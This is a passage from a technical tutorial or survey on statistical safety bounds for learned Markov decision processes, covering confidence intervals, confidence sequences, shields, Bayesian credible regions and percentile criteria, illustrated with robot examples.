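| Hoeffding | 0.064 | 0.96 | 103 million |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.013 | 0.48 | 65,000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0083 | 0.34 | 41,000 |

The last column differs so much because Hoeffding's half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, while the Clopper–Pearson limit for an unobserved event shrinks in proportion to the number itself. For safety, where the important transitions are the rare ones, the choice of interval can matter more than the amount of data. (An engineer can also bound the whole distribution of an action at once, with what is known as an L1 region.)

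### Dividing the error rate, not the width

Dividing δ by the number of transitions widens the intervals only a little, because γ enters the formulas only through its logarithm. Hoeffding's half-width is 0.043 with one unknown transition, 0.064 with 100, and 0.094 with a million.

The error rate has to be divided by the number of unknowns, as Schnitzer and colleagues do in their work on shared parameters. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, print a formula that divides the width of the interval instead. In the corridor, this would shrink the width from 0.043 to 0.00043. If a transition really had probability one half, such an interval would be correct only when exactly 500 of the 1,000 samples went that way, which happens 2.5% of the time. The guarantee needs 99.95%. The printed formula also makes intervals narrower as the number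 of unknowns grows, when they should become wider. Their stated result, that the true model lies in the learned set with the chosen confidence, does follow from Hoeffding's inequality once the error rate is divided. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) divide it correctly in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and Jansen also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

### Choosing a policy

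The corridor offers no choices. In a general MDP, let V(s) be the worst-case probability of failure from state s under the best policy. It is 1 in a failure state, 0 in a state from which failure is impossible, and otherwise

V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over μ of Σ μ(s′)·V(s′) ].

Here μ ranges over the distributions whose probabilities lie within the intervals for s and a. The inner maximum is the worst-first calculation described earlier. A solver applies the equation to all states repeatedly until the values converge. The robust policy takes the minimising action in each state, and its bound b is V at the initial state.

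If the solver starts from V = 0, its values approach the probability of failure from below, so stopping early would understate it. A safety bound should instead come from values that converge from above, which Kueffner and colleagues note are available through a more involved calculation.

### Why the bound covers every policy

Petrik and Russel's observation that such a bound is valid for all policies at once takes only a few lines to prove. Let C(D) be the interval MDP learned from the data D, and let E be the event that it contains the true model M. By the union bound, E has probability at least 1 − δ. For any policy π, let b_π(D) be the largest failure probability of π over the models in C(D). When E occurs, M is one of the models in that maximum, so the true failure probability f_π(M) is at most b_π(D). The event E doesn't depend on π, so when it occurs the inequality holds for all policies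 together:

Pr[ f_π(M) ≤ b_π(D) for every π | M ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A policy that the engineer picks after studying D is one of these policies, so its bound holds with the same confidence.

Testing policies one at a time doesn't give this protection. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies on separate runs, computes a 95% upper bound on each one's failure probability, and deploys the policy with the lowest bound. The chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as 64%. If all 20 policies are equally dangerous, any false bound is lower than every true one, so the engineer deploys a policy with a false bound whenever there is one.

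This protection makes the bound much looser, though. The 50,000 clean samples in the corridor could come from 1,000 complete runs without a failure. For a single policy fixed in advance, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% upper limit of 0.003 on the failure probability, more than a hundred times lower than the 0.34 from the intervals. The interval bound is higher because it allows every cell in the same model to be as bad as its own 1,000 samples permit. Testing complete runs is therefore much better when there is only one policy to assess. The interval model is worth using, despite its looser bound, when the engineer wants to use the data to choose among many policies.

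### Sampling until the interval is narrow enough

The proof assumes that the size of the data set doesn't depend on the data. In practice it usually does, because engineers sample, build the intervals, solve the model and, if the bounds are too far apart, collect more data and try again. Kueffner and colleagues show that most published methods of this kind use the full δ at every attempt, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. They list six such works, including the 2022 paper by Suilen and colleagues.

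An interval with a 5% error rate misses the true value in 5% of data sets if the sample size is fixed in advance. If the interval is checked at both 100 and 200 samples, the chance that it misses at least once is about 8%, and with ten equally spaced checks the chance is about 19%. Stopping when the interval looks good can select the checks at which it misses.

Kueffner and colleagues give a counterexample that makes this as bad as possible. Recast in terms of failure, it concerns a machine that fails if a fault occurs and the backup then also breaks down. A fault has probability p, and the backup always breaks down, so the true failure probability is p. The engineer doesn't know that the backup always breaks down and has hardly tested it, so its interval is still 0 to 1. If U is the upper limit on the probability of a fault, the interval for failure runs from 0 to U. The engineer stops sampling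 when this interval is narrower than ε, and ε happens to equal p. Sampling therefore stops when U falls below p, and the reported interval then excludes the true failure probability.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average will at some point differ from the true probability by more than any fixed number of standard errors. With probability one, therefore, U eventually falls below p and the procedure stops, so every bound it reports is false.

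It is less clear how much this matters in practice. At p = 1/2, the fluctuations guaranteed by the law of the iterated logarithm reach Hoeffding's half-width only after e^(2/δ) samples, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for δ = 0.05. The procedure can stop at a wrong moment much earlier, but this is not guaranteed. Kueffner and colleagues report that they could not find a case in which the existing Hoeffding-based tools fail reliably, because the inequality is so conservative. Clopper–Pearson intervals are tighter and leave less slack, and they cite a 2010 analysis in which repeated use of these intervals missed the stated confidence for some settings. Without a different proof, an engineer who reuses δ has no guarantee, even if the stated confidence happens to hold.

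### Intervals that stay valid

The simplest repair is to divide δ over the checks as well, for example δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. Ashok and colleagues described this in their paper, but Kueffner and colleagues found that the original code didn't distribute the confidence properly. If the engineer checks after every 100 samples, halving shrinks the error rate so fast that Hoeffding's half-width never falls below 0.059, however long sampling continues. To avoid this limit, the engineer has to make the checks progressively rarer or shrink the error rate more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/i² at the i-th check.

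A confidence sequence solves the problem more directly. It is a sequence of intervals C₁, C₂, … with

Pr[ p is in C_t for every t ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee's probability covers all t at once, rather than each t separately as with an ordinary confidence interval, so the engineer may look at the results after every sample and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee.

One way to construct such a sequence is by betting. For each candidate value q, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against q. Before each sample, the gambler uses the samples so far to make a prediction, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The gambler's money is then multiplied by the probability that the prediction gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome under q. If q is the true value, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's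 money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence keeps the values of q for which the gambler's money hasn't yet reached 1/δ. The intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, but better predictions make them narrower.

For the corridor, suppose the gambler starts from a flat Beta distribution and updates it after each sample. After N samples without a topple, the predictions have given the record a combined probability of 1/(N + 1), while q gives it (1 − q)ᴺ. With γ = 0.0005, the values that survive are those with

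(1 − q)ᴺ ≥ γ/(N + 1).

For N = 1,000 the upper limit is 0.0144, compared with 0.0083 for the Clopper–Pearson interval, and the bound on failure rises from 0.34 to 0.52. That is the price of being free to stop at any time. The Beta distribution looks like a prior, but here it only determines how the gambler bets, and the coverage holds for every true p. (Other confidence sequences use a posterior over whole models in a similar way.)

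Even without deliberate checking, the number of visits to a state can depend on what happened there when samples come from complete runs. A confidence sequence also handles this case. For example, if a robot retries a stuck door until it opens, the number of attempts is not fixed in advance and the last one always succeeds.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmark MDPs, with 320 combinations of model and method, and counted the samples each needed to reach the required precision. They averaged ten runs per combination, limited each run to 120 seconds, and counted a timeout as twice the worst method's total. To score a method, they divided its sample count on each model by the best method's count on that model, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. The geometric mean keeps one extreme model from dominating the score.

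Their reimplementation of Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method scored 50, which is where the reported 50-fold saving comes from. The best single method scored 1.3, so switching to it gives about a 38-fold saving. This method bounds the expected value of the next state directly, without dividing the error rate among the outcomes of an action.

Confidence sequences account for only part of this difference. The 2019 method collects its runs in batches of at least 100,000, so it cannot stop early on an easy model, and it uses Hoeffding-style intervals. A conventional loop with Clopper–Pearson intervals, much smaller batches and a properly divided error rate scored 5.9. The best new method needs four to five times fewer samples than that loop.

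### Transitions that nobody has seen

If a robot has never been observed to topple, an upper limit of 0.0083 on the probability of toppling gives a usable bound for 50 cells. The bound is uninformative for a robot that patrols indefinitely, because 1 − (1 − 0.0083)ⁿ approaches 1 as the number of exposures n grows. The true probability that the robot eventually topples may be 0, if toppling is impossible, or 1, if it is merely very rare. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. The chance of eventually tossing heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, and no finite series of tails can show which is true.

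The engineer therefore has to assume something about which transitions exist. One option is to assume a known graph, which lists every possible next state for each state and action. Any transition not on the list has probability exactly zero in every model in the set.

The other option is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability, p_min. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use this assumption. If the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible. In each cell of the corridor, all 1,000 samples advanced, so the lower limit for advancing is 0.9917. If p_min is 0.01, this exceeds the required 0.99, and the engineer can rule out toppling with the stated confidence. If p_min is 0.001, the engineer needs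 about 8,300 samples in the cell, all advancing, to draw the same conclusion.

Without a graph of the possible transitions, the error rate must also be divided among transitions between every pair of states. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has four million potential transitions, but the intervals widen slowly as this number grows because their width depends on its logarithm.

Which assumption is easier to defend depends on the system. Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption because bounds on the rates are typically known for systems such as chemical reactions. Kueffner and colleagues also quote the opposite view for systems with uncertain error rates, where engineers can list what might go wrong but cannot say how unlikely it is. Safety cases often involve systems of the second kind. A data set cannot confirm either assumption, and a failure the engineer forgot to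 include in the graph contributes nothing to b.

### Shields from learned intervals

A shield is a filter that stops an agent from taking actions that are too dangerous, both while it learns and after deployment. Probabilistic shields have usually required exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Two papers from 2026 build shields from learned intervals instead.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gives the agent a budget for its probability of failure. If at most 10% of runs may fail, a robot starts with a budget of 0.10. Suppose a shortcut leads to a wet floor with a probability of at most 0.2, according to the learned interval, and otherwise to a dry one. From the wet floor, even the safest policy may fail with probability 0.3. The shield allows the shortcut if the robot's budget becomes 0.3 on the wet floor and 0.05 on the dry one, because the worst-case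 average, 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, does not exceed the starting budget. If the robot reaches the dry floor, it must keep its remaining risk within 0.05.

Every policy that respects the budgets keeps the worst-case failure probability of the whole run within the original 10%. If the true model lies in the learned set, the same limit holds on the real system. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. When the worst-case values are exact, the shield allows every policy that is safe for every model in the learned set. The agent therefore gives up performance only because of the remaining uncertainty about the model, which more data reduce.

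The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and 95% confidence. Shields built from observed frequencies alone often broke the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, while the interval-based shields met it. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Each evaluation used 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it. Even 45 episodes without a violation would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 6%.

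Galesloot and colleagues study an agent that has only a fixed data set. They assume a known graph, build Hoeffding intervals, and block an action if taking it and then following the safest policy has a worst-case probability of failure above a threshold θ. On four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each, shielding generally improved performance most when data were scarce. In their Pacman game, which has about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the average of all unshielded results at every data set size.

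Their guarantee applies the threshold to each action separately and ignores the risks that the agent has already taken, so the risk over a whole run can exceed the threshold. With θ = 0.2, an agent could take five actions in a row that each carry a risk of just under 20%, as long as a safe continuation exists after each one, and it would fail in about 67% of runs. Galesloot and colleagues say they disregard past risk to keep the problem tractable. In states where no action meets the threshold, their shield allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. For a deployer who needs a bound on the whole run, the budget method is the better choice.

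### Using what the transitions have in common

The corridor's bound of 0.34 treats the 50 floors as unrelated. If the engineer knows that the floor is the same throughout, all 50,000 samples can be used to estimate one probability. In this method, which Schnitzer and colleagues call parameter tying, transitions with the same formula share their counts, and the error rate is divided among only the distinct formulas. The corridor has two, p for toppling and 1 − p for advancing. The upper limit on p falls to 0.000088, which lowers the bound on failure from 0.34 to 0.0044.

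The transitions are often related but not identical. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. The chance that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. An interval for the success rate at one position confines (θ₁, θ₂) to a strip of the plane. The intersection of the strips from all positions is a confidence region, which contains the true reliabilities whenever every interval contains the true success rate at its position.

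Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at position A, where the data give an interval of 0.80 to 0.84 for the success rate. At position B, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the interval is 0.88 to 0.92. The rover has never visited position C, where the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so C considered alone would get the interval from 0 to 1. But the success rate at C is twice the rate at A, minus the rate at B, so it must lie between 0.68 and 0.80.

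Finding the best policy for the exact region is NP-hard in general, because the same θ₁ and θ₂ apply everywhere, so a solver can't treat each state separately. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use larger sets that are easier to handle. The most practical is an interval MDP whose bounds are the smallest and largest values of each formula over the region. The larger set contains the true model whenever the region does, so the confidence level doesn't change.

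In the experiments, each method used the same 100,000 simulated runs to bound the value of the optimal policy at 99.9% confidence. For the smallest version of the rover problem, with about 192,000 states, intervals with parameter tying only bounded the probability of success between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared parameters narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515, and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gains were smaller where tying already worked well. In the largest aircraft-collision problem, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.628 to 0.754.

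This requires one more assumption, that the formulas are right. The data can partly check it. If the formulas are right, the intervals contradict each other and leave the region empty with probability at most δ. An empty region is therefore evidence against the formulas, and the engineer can go back to the plain intervals. However, a region that isn't empty doesn't show that the formulas are right. If the weights for position C were wrong, the interval of 0.68 to 0.80 would be wrong too, and without samples from C the engineer couldn't detect the error.

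### What the deployer can rely on

The deployer has a guarantee about the procedure. It covers every policy, but it doesn't give a 95% probability that the bound is true for the robot in question. The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, so a manufacturer and a regulator who disagree about how safe the robot is likely to be can still accept the same bound b.

The guarantee also requires the transition probabilities to be the same in use as they were during sampling. If someone polishes the corridor after the data are collected and raises the chance of toppling to 0.02 per cell, the robot fails in 64% of runs, while the certified bound remains 34%. More samples from the old floor would widen this gap, because they would lower the bound without affecting the real risk. Suilen and colleagues write that PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes, and they propose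 intervals built from priors for that situation, because such intervals can widen again.

The samples must also come from the system the deployer will use. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator, so their guarantee applies to the simulator's transition probabilities and carries over to a physical robot only if those probabilities are correct for the robot. Finally, the robot must identify its state exactly, and the model must list every action available in that state. If the robot mistakes a wet cell for a dry one, it adds the outcomes to the wrong count, and the resulting intervals don't describe either cell.

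## Ten observed transitions: a confidence region and a credible region from the same data

Intervals learned from a thousand samples per cell gave a usable bound for the corridor. With only ten samples, how the engineer represents uncertainty about the model matters much more, and Petrik and Russell give an example small enough to work through. A robot in state 1 takes its only action and ends up in state 1, 2 or 3. The true probabilities, which the engineer doesn't know, are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In ten tries, the robot ended up in state 1 three times, state 2 twice and state 3 five times. With a flat Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, these counts give the posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6).

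Suppose the run ends after one step and only state 1 counts as a success. The engineer wants a lower bound on the success probability p₁ at the 90% level, so δ = 0.1.

### A region built without a prior

Petrik and Russell don't give each transition its own interval. They bound the whole distribution over next states at once, using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences |pᵢ − qᵢ| between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. An L1 region contains every distribution within some radius ψ of a centre. In the frequentist version the centre is the observed frequencies, and the radius is

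ψ = √[ (2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) ],

where n is the number of samples of the action, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The factor 2^S comes from a union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of states. There are 2^S groups, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap for each of them. The factor S · A shares the error rate among all state-action pairs.

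For ten samples and three states, ψ is 1.047. Moving probability x from state 1 to the other states changes the L1 distance by 2x, because state 1 loses x and the others gain x. Within the region, the shift can therefore be as large as ψ/2 ≈ 0.52. The estimated probability of state 1 is only 0.3, so the lower bound on p₁ is zero.

The observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities exactly, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the zero bound. With the same frequencies, the engineer would need about 31 samples before the bound rose above zero. In larger models, the 2^S term makes the samples needed per state grow in proportion to the number of states, so the whole data set has to grow roughly with the square of that number.

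### A region built from the posterior

The credible region has the same shape, but its centre is the posterior mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), and its radius is the smallest that captures 90% of the posterior probability. No formula gives this radius, so the engineer draws many models from the posterior, measures each one's distance from the mean, and takes the distance that 90% of the models don't exceed. For Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) the radius is about 0.50, less than half the Hoeffding radius. The worst model in the region lowers the probability of state 1 by about 0.25, which gives a lower bound of 0.056.

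This calculation uses all of δ for the single unknown distribution. Petrik and Russell's general formula divides δ by S · A, which is 3 here. With that division, the radius grows to about 0.61 and the bound drops almost to zero. The Hoeffding bound is zero with or without the division.

Write v_π(M) for the return of policy π in the true model M, and v̂_π(D) for its worst return over the region computed from the data D. For the Hoeffding region, Petrik and Russell prove

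Pr[ v̂_π(D) ≤ v_π(M) for every π | M ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and for the credible region

Pr[ v̂_π(D) ≤ v_π(M) for every π | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Both proofs use the same worst-case argument as the corridor's interval bound. The first theorem is a confidence statement. If the robot repeated its ten tries many times under the same true probabilities, at least 90% of the resulting regions would contain those probabilities. The second theorem is a posterior statement. Given the observed counts of 3, 2 and 5, the models inside the region have at least 90% of the posterior probability.

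### The percentile criterion

A Bayesian engineer can also skip the region and apply the percentile criterion directly:

maximise y over π and y, subject to Pr[ v_π(M) ≥ y | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The example has only one policy, and its return is p₁, which has the posterior Beta(4, 9). The 10th percentile of that distribution is 0.154, nearly three times the bound from the credible region.

| Lower bound on p₁ (true value 0.3) | Value |
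|---|---|
| Hoeffding region | 0 |
| Credible region | 0.056 |
| One-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for p₁ alone | 0.116 |
| Posterior percentile of p₁ | 0.154 |

The Clopper–Pearson limit uses no prior, yet it is twice the bound from the credible region. Most of the improvement from 0 to 0.154 therefore comes from bounding one number instead of a whole distribution, and less from the prior. The limit is valid as long as the engineer knew before seeing the data that p₁ was the number of interest.

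The posterior percentile doesn't have the frequentist guarantee. If the true p₁ were 0.15, the reported bound would be too high whenever the robot reached state 1 three or more times, which happens in 18% of data sets instead of the permitted 10%. The error rate is exactly 10% only when averaged over true models drawn from the prior. An engineer who started from Dirichlet(10, 1, 1), believing state 1 was by far the most likely outcome, would report a bound of about 0.46, well above the true 0.3.

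A reviewer of Petrik and Russell's paper made this objection, and added that someone with an accurate prior could simply compute the policy with the best average return and ignore robustness. The objection is right, but the added claim confuses a good average return with robustness. A policy with a good average may still do badly in a tenth of the plausible models, and someone deploying one robot will face only one of those models.

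### Why the percentile is hard to compute

The example has one step. Suppose instead that the robot must pass two such junctions, with independent posteriors Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), and succeeds only if it moves to the counterpart of state 1 at both. Its success probability is the product of the two transition probabilities, and the 10% point of that product is about 0.034. A state-by-state calculation would multiply the two separate 10% points and get 0.024, because a percentile of a product is not generally the product of the percentiles. With more steps and a choice of actions, the models that make up the worst tenth also depend on the policy.

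Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently while others are intractable. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes Chen and Bowling's k-of-N measures, a family of substitutes that average over the k worst of N sampled models. They work for general forms of uncertainty, but computation grows exponentially with the length of the task because the best policy may depend on the entire history.

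Robust MDPs avoid the problem by using a lower bound. If a set of models has posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, the worst return over the set satisfies the constraint in the percentile criterion, so it can't exceed the best possible y. For the two junctions, the engineer can assign half of the error rate to each and use the 5% point of p₁, 0.123, for both. The product, 0.015, is a valid bound but less than half of 0.034. It is lower because treating the junctions separately allows for the worst case at both, which is unlikely.

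### More region than the bound needs

Petrik and Russell show that, in the Bayesian setting, a set can guarantee a return with 95% confidence without having a 95% chance of containing the true model. For example, suppose the set contains only the distribution (0.154, 0.400, 0.446). Its posterior probability is zero, since the true model is certainly not exactly this one. But its worst-case success probability is 0.154, and the true success probability is at least that high with 90% posterior probability, so the guarantee on the return is the same as before.

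The credible region wastes probability by excluding models that wouldn't violate the bound, including those with an unusually high p₁ and those that split the failures between states 2 and 3 in unusual proportions. The region also gives a valid bound for every assignment of values to the next states, although the engineer will use only one.

The ideal set depends on the value function, which gives the policy's expected return from each state. In the example, the value function is (1, 0, 0), and the ideal set is every distribution with p₁ ≥ 0.154. In a real MDP, the value function isn't known in advance, because it depends on the policy, which depends on the set, which should in turn depend on the value function. Petrik and Russell point out that avoiding this circularity by intersecting the ideal sets for all possible value functions isn't safe in general, because a percentile isn't a convex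 function.

Their algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), goes round this loop until it finds a consistent answer:

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For each state-action pair and each value function on the list, use posterior samples to find the level that the expected value of the next state exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
3. For each pair, build the smallest L1 region that contains at least one distribution at or below each of these levels.
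4. Solve the robust MDP with these regions, which gives a policy and a new value function.
5. Check whether every region also contains a distribution at or below the level for the new value function. If so, stop and report the robust return. Otherwise add the new function to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, the true value for each state-action pair exceeds that pair's worst case with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, this holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case the reported return is a valid lower bound. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, so the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

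### Why the same trick needs a prior

RSVF chooses the value function after seeing the data. The Bayesian guarantee still holds, because every probability in it is conditional on D, and anything computed from D is a constant once D is fixed.

In a frequentist guarantee, the data are random, and so is the value function computed from them. Suppose that all three next states have a true probability of 1/3, and that the engineer computes a 90% Clopper–Pearson lower limit from ten samples. For a state chosen in advance, the limit exceeds 1/3 when the count is six or more, which happens in 7.7% of data sets. If the engineer instead picks whichever state came up most often, the limit exceeds 1/3 whenever any state's count reaches six, which happens in 23% of data sets. RSVF would make the same kind of selection from the data at every state-action pair.

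A confidence region avoids this problem, as it did for the choice of policy, by covering every value function at once. Another option is to use part of the data to choose the value function and the rest to compute the bound, but this leaves fewer samples for the bound, which is a serious drawback with only ten transitions.

### How much the methods gain

In their smallest test, Petrik and Russell considered one action with five possible next states, with values from 1 to 5. They drew the true model from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 data sets of each size up to 100 transitions, and set the confidence level at 95%. The credible region gave tighter bounds than the Hoeffding region, and RSVF's were tighter still. The Hoeffding and credible-region bounds were false in 0% of cases, and RSVF's in about 5%, the error rate that 95% confidence allows. Because the true models came from the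 prior, the test confirms the calculation but doesn't show what would happen if the prior were wrong.

A second version used an informative prior on mean daily demand, a normal distribution centred on 3. The next state was the stock left after a day's demand, and the engineer had to learn only the mean instead of a whole distribution. The credible region improved on the Hoeffding region by much more than it had under the uniform prior.

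The same pattern appeared in complete MDPs. RiverSwim is a standard benchmark in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river. With a uniform prior, the credible region was only slightly better than the Hoeffding region there, while RSVF was substantially better than both. In a pest-control model with 20 population levels and two actions, the prior included the equation for population growth. The credible region benefited considerably from this information, and RSVF again did better.

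None of the robust methods reported a false bound in either MDP. For RiverSwim, zero false bounds in 100 repetitions put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, while the guarantee allows 5%. Even RSVF was therefore more conservative than necessary, as Petrik and Russell acknowledge.

The computed guarantee is weaker than the one in the theorem. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 posterior samples for each state-action pair. They divided δ = 0.1 among the pest model's 40 pairs, so they needed the 0.25% quantile of the posterior for each pair. In 1,000 samples, that quantile falls between the second and third lowest values.

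### Shaping the region

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, which Petrik and Russel both worked on, still uses a credible region but changes its shape. The guarantee depends on the region's span, the difference between the highest and lowest expected next-state value that the region allows. The paper proves that the robust return falls short of the best percentile by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the MDP's discount factor. The algorithm first solves the MDP for the average model to get a rough value function. It then weights the L1 distance so that errors in important directions count for more, and recomputes the radius so that the region again has posterior probability 1 − δ.

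The comparison below covers five standard problems at δ = 0.05, with one fixed data set for each. The loss is the gap between the guaranteed return and the return predicted under the average model, divided by the absolute value of the predicted return, so a smaller loss is better.

| Problem | Bayesian, plain L1 | Bayesian, weighted L1 | Frequentist, plain L1 | Frequentist, weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
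| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Before weighting, the Bayesian and frequentist guarantees are close in four of the five problems. Weighting reduces the loss by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. In the cart-pole problem, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the two losses are nearly equal before weighting, but afterward they are 0.12 in the Bayesian setting and 0.77 in the frequentist one. A strict frequentist guarantee also requires the engineer to choose the weights from separate data, for the same reason that RSVF fails to provide such a guarantee.

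### Dropping the region

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove the region altogether. Their method works like ordinary dynamic programming, except that each update replaces the expected value of an action by its α-percentile over the posterior:

v(s) = max over actions a of the α-percentile of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ],

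where p varies over posterior samples and r is the reward. This percentile is also called the value at risk. With α = δ/S, the resulting v(s) is a lower bound on the policy's true return with posterior probability 1 − δ. The error rate is divided only among the states, because a fixed policy takes one action in each. Unlike RSVF, the calculation always converges.

Lobo and colleagues also quantify how oversized credible regions are. With plenty of data, any credible region is wider in some direction than the set their method implicitly uses, by a factor of at least

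√(χ²) / z,

where χ² is the 1 − α percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and z is that of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.05, the factor is about 1.5 for three states and 5 for fifty, and it grows roughly with the square root of S.

Both papers illustrate their gains with the posterior Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), returns of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 for the three next states, and δ = 0.2. The weighted region raises the guaranteed return from −0.06 to 0.16. Lobo and colleagues report 0.025 for their credible region and 0.17 for the percentile. The return is 0.25 − 1.25p₃ and p₃ has the posterior Beta(1, 20), so the exact percentile is 0.153. The reported 0.16 and 0.17 are both slightly too high, and a return of at least 0.17 has posterior probability 73% instead of the 80% that δ requires.

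Estimating a percentile from too few samples can produce errors of this size. According to a formula in the second paper, about 1,500 posterior samples would bring the error in this example below 0.01 with 95% confidence. The engineer can easily reduce this kind of error by generating more samples on a computer, whereas collecting more real transitions may be expensive or dangerous.

In experiments at δ = 0.05, Lobo and colleagues scored each policy by the 5th percentile of its return over held-out models from the same posterior. In an inventory problem, their method scored 458, compared with 454 for the best credible region and 0 for a Hoeffding region. In the smaller of two pest-control tests, it scored −3,102, compared with −5,290 for the best credible region. A method that optimises average return scored slightly higher on inventory, at 461. At δ = 0.3 it also won in RiverSwim and the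 larger pest-control test, as expected, because the score then leaves out the worst 30% of models.

The remaining weakness, as with the two junctions, is that the updates treat the uncertainty at each state separately, so they can't use correlations between states or the fact that things are unlikely to go wrong at every state at once.

### Other summaries of the posterior

Recent work replaces the percentile with other summaries, which can differ widely. For the ten transitions, the posterior median of p₁ is about 0.30 and the mean is 0.31, but the average over the worst tenth of the posterior is 0.117. This average, called the conditional value at risk, is always at least as cautious as the percentile and is easier to optimise because it is convex.

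Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for chance within a model and another for doubt about the model. In their example, a policymaker protects the average income of the poorest 5%, averaged over the worst half of the income distributions that are plausible under the prior. A safety engineer could likewise examine the worst 5% of runs under the worst half of the models. Merging both kinds of uncertainty into a single distribution of outcomes would hide whether a bad result came from chance or from doubt about the model. Their method applies both measures again at every step, which makes a state-by-state calculation possible, but the result isn't the risk of the whole return under one fixed unknown model.

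*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) tracks the 10th posterior percentile of the current policy's return while the agent is still learning. It draws 147 transition models from the Dirichlet posterior, computes the return exactly in each, and takes the fifteenth lowest. This estimate is reasonable, but it is above the true percentile about half the time. The ninth lowest return would be below the true percentile with more than 95% probability.

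For systems too large for tables of counts, researchers usually train several neural networks on the same data and treat them as samples from the posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) optimises the average return over such an ensemble, and notes that this is less pessimistic than taking the worst case over every model the posterior allows. In the three-state example, that worst case would be a success probability of zero. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways to predict a policy's real return from an ensemble, and finds that the median tracks it most closely. The median is still a poor safety bound, because half of the posterior lies below it.

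With few networks, taking the lowest return in the ensemble isn't cautious enough. Even if ten networks were independent samples from the exact posterior, the lowest of their returns would exceed the 5th percentile with probability 60%. It takes 59 such samples to bring that probability below 5%.

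## A robot's mission: the posterior probability that a specification holds

With the ten transitions, the engineer fixed a probability, such as 90%, and looked for the best bound that held with that probability. In practice, the bound often comes first. A contract may require a robot to complete at least 90% of its missions, which requires a failure probability of at most 0.1. The buyer then wants to know the probability that the robot meets this requirement, which Bayesian verification calculates.

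### Three steps

Suppose a fruit-picking robot has a mission with two parts. It positions itself beside a fruit, which succeeds with an unknown probability θ₁, and then picks the fruit, which succeeds with an unknown probability θ₂. If either part fails, so does the mission. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, verify such a system as follows:

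1. Find the feasible set Θ_φ, which contains all parameter values for which the specification φ holds. For the robot, these are the pairs with θ₁θ₂ ≥ 0.9.
2. Collect data D and compute the posterior distribution of each parameter.
3. Integrate the posterior over the feasible set.

The result is

C = Pr[ the system satisfies φ | D ] = ∫ over Θ_φ of Π p(θᵢ | D) dθ.

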